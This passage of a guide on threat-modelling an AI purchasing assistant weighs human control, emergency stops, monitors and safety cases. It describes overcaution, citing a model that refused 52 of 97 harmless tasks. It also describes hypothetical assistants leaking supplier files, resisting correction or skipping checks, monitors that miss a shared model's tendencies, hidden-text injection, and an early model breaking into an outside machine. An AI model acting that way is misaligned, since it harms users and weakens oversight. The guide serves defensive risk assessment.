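Some safeguards reduce the risk in one role but increase it in another. An assistant that always obeys its user would have followed the ban on sending out the supplier file, and would stop when told to. It would also export the file for the employee who has a buyer for it, and send suppliers false payment confirmations if management ordered it to. An assistant that is freer to refuse could decline both requests, but it could also resist correction or decide that a rule doesn't apply.

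Refusals also hinder honest users. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, so the rate may be much lower in real offices.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An assistant that followed it would have left the payment queries open instead of using the matching service.

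Putting human control first doesn't settle which human should have it. The purchasing assistant answers to a clerk, the clerk's manager, the company and the model's developer, who may want different things. If the clerk has the final say, the code helps the employee who has a buyer for the export. If the company's rules override the clerk's instructions, the assistant should refuse the export, but that doesn't protect the suppliers if the company itself is dishonest.

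The conflict is smaller if the developer treats refusing a task differently from resisting control. An assistant can decline to write false confirmations and still let the company switch it off. It shouldn't act on its own judgement in ways nobody authorised, such as disabling an account or sending the supplier file to a regulator. This restriction removes some protection for outsiders, since an assistant that only declines won't warn the suppliers, but it also limits the harm a model with bad judgement can do.

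A code of conduct, however it is worded, works only if the model has learned it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revision is meant to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models would follow it. A company worried that the assistant might act as an adversary would still need to be able to cancel the assistant's credentials.

### Who controls the emergency stop?

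In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Deciding who is authorised is hard, because anyone who can stop the assistant can also misuse that power. A criminal who takes over a manager's account could halt the assistant on the day supplier payments are due and demand money to restart it. If a typed message were enough to stop the assistant, a line of white text hidden on a white page might also stop it.

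The manufacturer could put the stop control in separate software and let any member of the purchasing staff use it, but require two people to restart the assistant. This makes it easy to stop a leak but accepts some risk of disruption, which is sensible for a purchasing department because staff can open the mail themselves for a day.

The assistant's emergency stop should not also turn off the check on outgoing mail. Otherwise the employee who has a buyer for the file could use the stop to disable the check, then send the file by hand. The trade-off also changes when stopping the model is itself dangerous. In Brauchler's factory, for example, anyone who switches off the model that halts dangerous machines has to leave the fixed safety check running.

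## How can a team combine the three roles in one assessment?

The team can assess the manufacturer's purchasing assistant as a victim, a tool and an adversary in one assessment, separating what the assistant can do from why it might do it. This can keep the manufacturer from paying for some safeguards twice and overlooking the ones that conflict, as it probably would if it assessed each role separately.

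### Seven steps

1. List what the company and its partners could lose, with the worst outcome for each. Include anything the assistant must never do, whatever the benefit.
2. List everything the assistant can do, without asking why it would.
3. Go through that list four times, looking for harm caused by an outsider, by a user, by the assistant's own habits or aims, and by error.
4. Mark the conditions that several of these passes have in common.
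5. Put controls on the shared conditions first.
6. Add controls for individual causes where a serious risk remains.
7. Decide which changes will reopen the assessment.

Much of this method is published practice. Microsoft advises teams to start with assets, set "never do" boundaries and review the result often. In Schneider's eight-step method, a team maps the system, traces attacks through it, turns the worst ones into attack trees, and then considers what would happen if each control failed. Step 3 uses Google DeepMind's grouping of causes by who intends harm and adds the victim role. The new synthesis is to make a separate pass for each cause and use the overlap to decide where controls go first. There is no evidence yet that it finds more threats than the methods it is based on.

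For the purchasing assistant, step 2 produces a short list. It can read the mailbox, look up any supplier's bank details, run scripts, write to anyone from the department's address and, if the company allows it, keep notes. It can also fail to pass something on, which matters because staff rely on it to read the mail. The four passes might then produce this:

| Worst outcome | Outsider | User | Own initiative | Error | Shared condition |
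|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier file leaves the company | Hidden text asks for it | An employee exports it for a buyer | The assistant sends it to a matching service | The assistant misreads a request about one supplier | One task can collect every supplier's records |
| A payment goes to the wrong account | A false supplier plants an account number in the notes | A clerk has the assistant pass on a friend's account number | The assistant skips a check that would keep a query open | The assistant confuses two suppliers with similar names | Staff pay new accounts on the assistant's word |
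| Nobody acts on a fraud warning | An email tells the assistant to ignore warnings | A clerk working with the fraudster has it archived | Passing it on would reopen a closed query | The assistant takes it for spam | Only the assistant reads the mailbox |

A control on the last column helps against all four causes. The harness can release only one supplier's records per task, and can apply that limit to scripts as well as email. Before the first payment to a new account, the accounts department can call the supplier on a number it already had. Someone outside purchasing can read a daily sample of the mail.

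Some risks remain. The employee with a buyer could collect the file one supplier at a time, so a second person should approve any unusual number of lookups. An assistant that tends to close queries needs a way to leave one open without penalty, and the team should test it with a long backlog to see whether it uses that option.

The company should repeat the assessment when it changes the model, gives the assistant new access, opens it to new users or has an incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* describes an OWASP framework from June 2026 that ranks agents on six levels and compares each agent's level with how well the company oversees it. An agent that writes and runs its own code is two levels above one that works with company data but can't run arbitrary code, so the scripting tool alone moves the purchasing assistant up two levels. If oversight is too weak for the new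 level, OWASP recommends investing in controls made for agents or cutting permissions until the existing controls are enough. A manufacturer that uses scripts only to compare invoices might find it cheaper to give them up.

### Ranking a threat that has no track record

The company can't fix everything at once, so it has to rank the threats, usually by multiplying probability by loss. Suppose a leak costs $200,000 if an outsider causes it and $300,000 if an employee sells the file. A leak on the assistant's own initiative costs $20 million, because every copy in the company has the same tendency and the leaking continues for months before anyone notices. The outgoing check is the improved one from the attack tree. A copy of the assistant's model runs it and catches most leaks, but passes nearly all of those that come from a tendency it shares with the assistant. All the figures are invented.

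| Cause | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that the check misses it | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's injection | 0.20 | 0.1 | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| User who means harm | 0.05 | 0.1 | $300,000 | $1,500 |
| Own initiative | 0.01 | 0.9 | $20 million | $180,000 |
| Own initiative, if much rarer | 0.0001 | 0.9 | $20 million | $1,800 |

If the annual probability is 0.01, the assistant's own initiative is by far the largest risk, but at 0.0001 it falls below injection. The two risks are equal at a probability of 4,000 ÷ (0.9 × 20,000,000), or about 1 in 4,500 a year.

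Records of past injection attacks exist, but they are distorted. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents for its 2026 list of risks to language model applications, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave practitioners' votes about three times the weight of the incident data. Practitioners ranked injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts would look the same if practitioners worried about injection too much.

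For misuse, the manufacturer can start from its experience of staff fraud before it had an assistant. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does something similar on a larger scale, first modelling the risk without AI and then estimating how AI changes it. Harm that the assistant causes on its own initiative has no such baseline, because it could not have happened before the manufacturer had an assistant.

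Testing can't fill the gap either. If forty clerks each make 50 requests a day for 250 working days, the assistant handles 500,000 requests a year, so a yearly probability of 0.01 is about one attempt in 50 million requests. Google DeepMind's monitor reviewed a million tasks. Even if a review of that size found no attempts, it could only rule out rates above about three in a million with 95% confidence, and that rate would mean 1.5 attempts a year at the manufacturer. This also assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that the tasks resemble purchasing. A test designed to elicit attempts needs far fewer runs to reveal a tendency, but it doesn't show how often the same conditions arise in ordinary work.

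### Impact first

Microsoft argues that teams should stop multiplying impact by likelihood, and instead use impact to set a threat's priority and likelihood to shape the response. It reasons that behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product, so multiplying a severe impact by a tiny likelihood gives false reassurance.

Part of this is a problem of units. A one-in-a-million fault would occur at the manufacturer about once every two years, so a team could get a sensible answer by multiplying the loss by that yearly rate. The better argument for Microsoft's rule is that nobody knows the likelihood of some threats to within a factor of a hundred, and multiplying a guess at the likelihood by a $20 million loss gives an equally uncertain result.

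Under Microsoft's rule, the manufacturer would examine the $20 million loss first, however unlikely it seemed. It would then use likelihood to choose the kind of response. Frequent failures need automated controls, so software should deal with hostile emails. Rare but severe failures may rely on manual escalation and human review, so a person could review and release any message containing more than one supplier's records.

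The rule lets anyone raise a threat's rank by imagining a bigger loss, so the team should require a path from an item listed in step 2 to that loss. The team also still has to decide how much to spend, which it can't do from impact alone.

A break-even probability is more useful here than an estimate, because people who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below a given figure. Suppose a checker from another developer would cost an extra $5,000 a year and would miss only 0.1 of the attempts the assistant makes on its own initiative, instead of 0.9. The checker is worth buying on those grounds if the yearly probability of an attempt is above 5,000 ÷ (0.8 × 20,000,000), or 1 in 3,200.

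A team can avoid much of the problem by controlling conditions that all three roles share. If a limit on records per task stopped nine in ten of the leaks that now get past the check, whatever their cause, it would save $4,950 a year on injection and misuse alone. A company that can install the limit for less than that doesn't have to settle how likely its assistant is to act on its own initiative.

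### Assuming the worst, within measured limits

Google DeepMind's roadmap assumes that the agent is misaligned instead of estimating how likely that is, and ties the safeguards to what tests show the model can do. Shah and Flynn explain that the model's ability to evade detection determines which of four levels of detection it needs, and its ability to carry out an attack determines which of three levels of prevention and response. Reviewers can read the record of a low-risk, reversible action afterwards, but the system has to block a major cyberattack before it happens.

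This replaces a question about motives with one about abilities, which are easier to test. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, points out that a capability is a source of risk and doesn't measure how large the risk is. The harm also depends on who uses the model, what it can reach and how well the target is defended. The purchasing assistant, for example, needs almost no skill to email a file. Even a weak model could do it, so tests of hacking ability give the company little reassurance and it has to rely on limiting access.

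The manufacturer can still use DeepMind's measurements. The roadmap tracks what share of the traffic the monitor covers, what share of misaligned behaviour it catches, and how long a response takes. Suppose the outgoing check catches 90% of planted leaks in email, but a fifth of all leaks go out through scripts, which it does not cover. It then catches 72% of all leaks, and the easiest improvement is to cover the scripts.

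### Arguing that the system is safe

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the assistant will not send out the supplier file", and breaks it into smaller claims with evidence for each. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* distinguishes three kinds of argument: that the model couldn't do the harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), and that it wouldn't try (alignment). The manufacturer can make a control argument because the harness releases one supplier's records per task, and tests confirm this. The team then looks for defeaters, which are conditions under which the argument fails, such as a script that can query the file directly.

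Safety cases have a built-in bias, because their writers set out to show that something is safe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that a persuasive case can hide failures nobody examined. Leveson's remedy is to try to show that the system is unsafe. The paper concludes that a safety case can use a map of possible failures as evidence but can't replace the map. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also criticises how AI developers have understood safety cases, and works through an example that begins with hazardous events.

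Anthropic's risk reports show how such arguments hold up in practice. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 had a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic later disclosed that an early version of the model had broken into an outside organisation's machine during an exercise. An incident can therefore go unreported for a long time, although this one did not occur in public use.

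A separate METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found that another of Anthropic's arguments didn't adequately support its conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents.

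*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, points out that the report relies most on the claim that models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight in secret. Finding no evidence of severe misalignment is reassuring if that claim is true, but much less so if it is false. Similarly, a year without leaks in the purchasing assistant's mail log is good evidence that it hasn't leaked information by email, but it isn't evidence about channels that nobody logs.

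### Asking experts for a number

The company could also ask experts to estimate the probability. In the Delphi technique, which Touzet and colleagues describe, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their answers. This limits the influence of the most outspoken expert but doesn't remove every bias. Touzet and colleagues warn that experts may overestimate a much-discussed theoretical risk compared with common but less interesting ones. A purchasing department, for example, might fear a scheming assistant more than a misread email. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate on.

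Suppose three experts put the yearly chance that the assistant makes an attempt on its own initiative at 1 in 50, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000. With the check run by a copy of the model, the expected losses are $360,000, $18,000 and $900. The ordinary average of the three probabilities gives an expected loss of about $126,000, nearly all of it from the highest estimate. The geometric mean, which treats the estimates as multiples of one another, gives $18,000. Neither average is obviously right, so the team should report the range and check which decisions change within it. For example, the checker from another developer is worth its $5,000 only under the two higher estimates.

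A more complex model won't necessarily help. Jackson and colleagues note that five uncertain quantities form ten pairs that could be correlated, and ten quantities form 45, yet most current models assume that all the quantities are independent. A small team is better off using a few numbers and understanding how they are related.

These approaches suit different decisions. Touzet and colleagues found that five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, each combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else. The manufacturer can do the same on a small scale by assuming the worst when it decides what the assistant must never be able to do, and using ranges when it decides how much to spend on the rest. A safety case is most useful when someone else, such as an insurer or a large customer, has to check the reasoning.

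### Who should own the assessment?

OWASP opposes separate safety and security teams for such agents, and wants safety and security staff to respond together to avoid misdiagnosing incidents. Its maturity framework calls for a named owner at the stage where a company has formal policies. Microsoft wants engineering, product and design staff to share the work. One person must still be able to make decisions, and at the manufacturer that person needs the authority to cut off the assistant's access.

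The head of IT security is probably a better choice to lead the assessment than the head of purchasing, as long as purchasing staff take part. The head of purchasing benefits when the assistant closes queries quickly and is also one of its users, so in the pass for dishonest users they would be assessing themselves. Purchasing staff should take part because they know what normal use looks like, such as how often an honest clerk needs more than one supplier's bank details.

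Security specialists know how outsiders get in and how staff abuse access, and they can set permissions and preserve logs. But their habit of looking for an attacker can mislead them when there isn't one. AI control researchers start by assuming that the model may be the problem. They know how to test a monitor with planted violations and why a copy of the assistant makes a poor checker. They can overlook people, though, as in the safety case that did not cover an AI helping an outsider.

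At Google DeepMind, the head of the alignment team and the head of security presented the roadmap together. Kahn reports one idea that needs knowledge of both alignment and security. Permissions change with each task, and a monitor checks for deviations from how that task normally looks.

A manufacturer with forty clerks won't employ an AI control researcher. It has to rely on its vendor for work it can't do well itself, such as testing the model's resistance to prompt injection, looking for unwanted behaviour and retraining the model. But only the manufacturer can decide what the assistant may reach, who may use it, and whether someone calls a supplier before paying into a new account.

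The manufacturer should also check what a vendor's assurance covers. Anthropic's February report dealt with catastrophic harm and excluded cases in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role. The manufacturer therefore can't use that report's "very low" rating to judge the risk from the employee with a buyer, or the risk of a leak of four hundred suppliers' bank details.

An outside certificate can fill part of the gap. Schneider describes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents whose certificates last a year, with retests every quarter. OWASP has published a table that matches AIUC-1's requirements to the risks in the Top 10 for agents, but cautions that a match "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". A certificate can show that the vendor restricts unsafe tool calls in general, but the manufacturer's own assistant might still be able to send out its supplier file. The manufacturer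 can test for this in an afternoon with a file of invented suppliers.

The contract should also leave the manufacturer enough time to rerun its own tests before the vendor changes the model.
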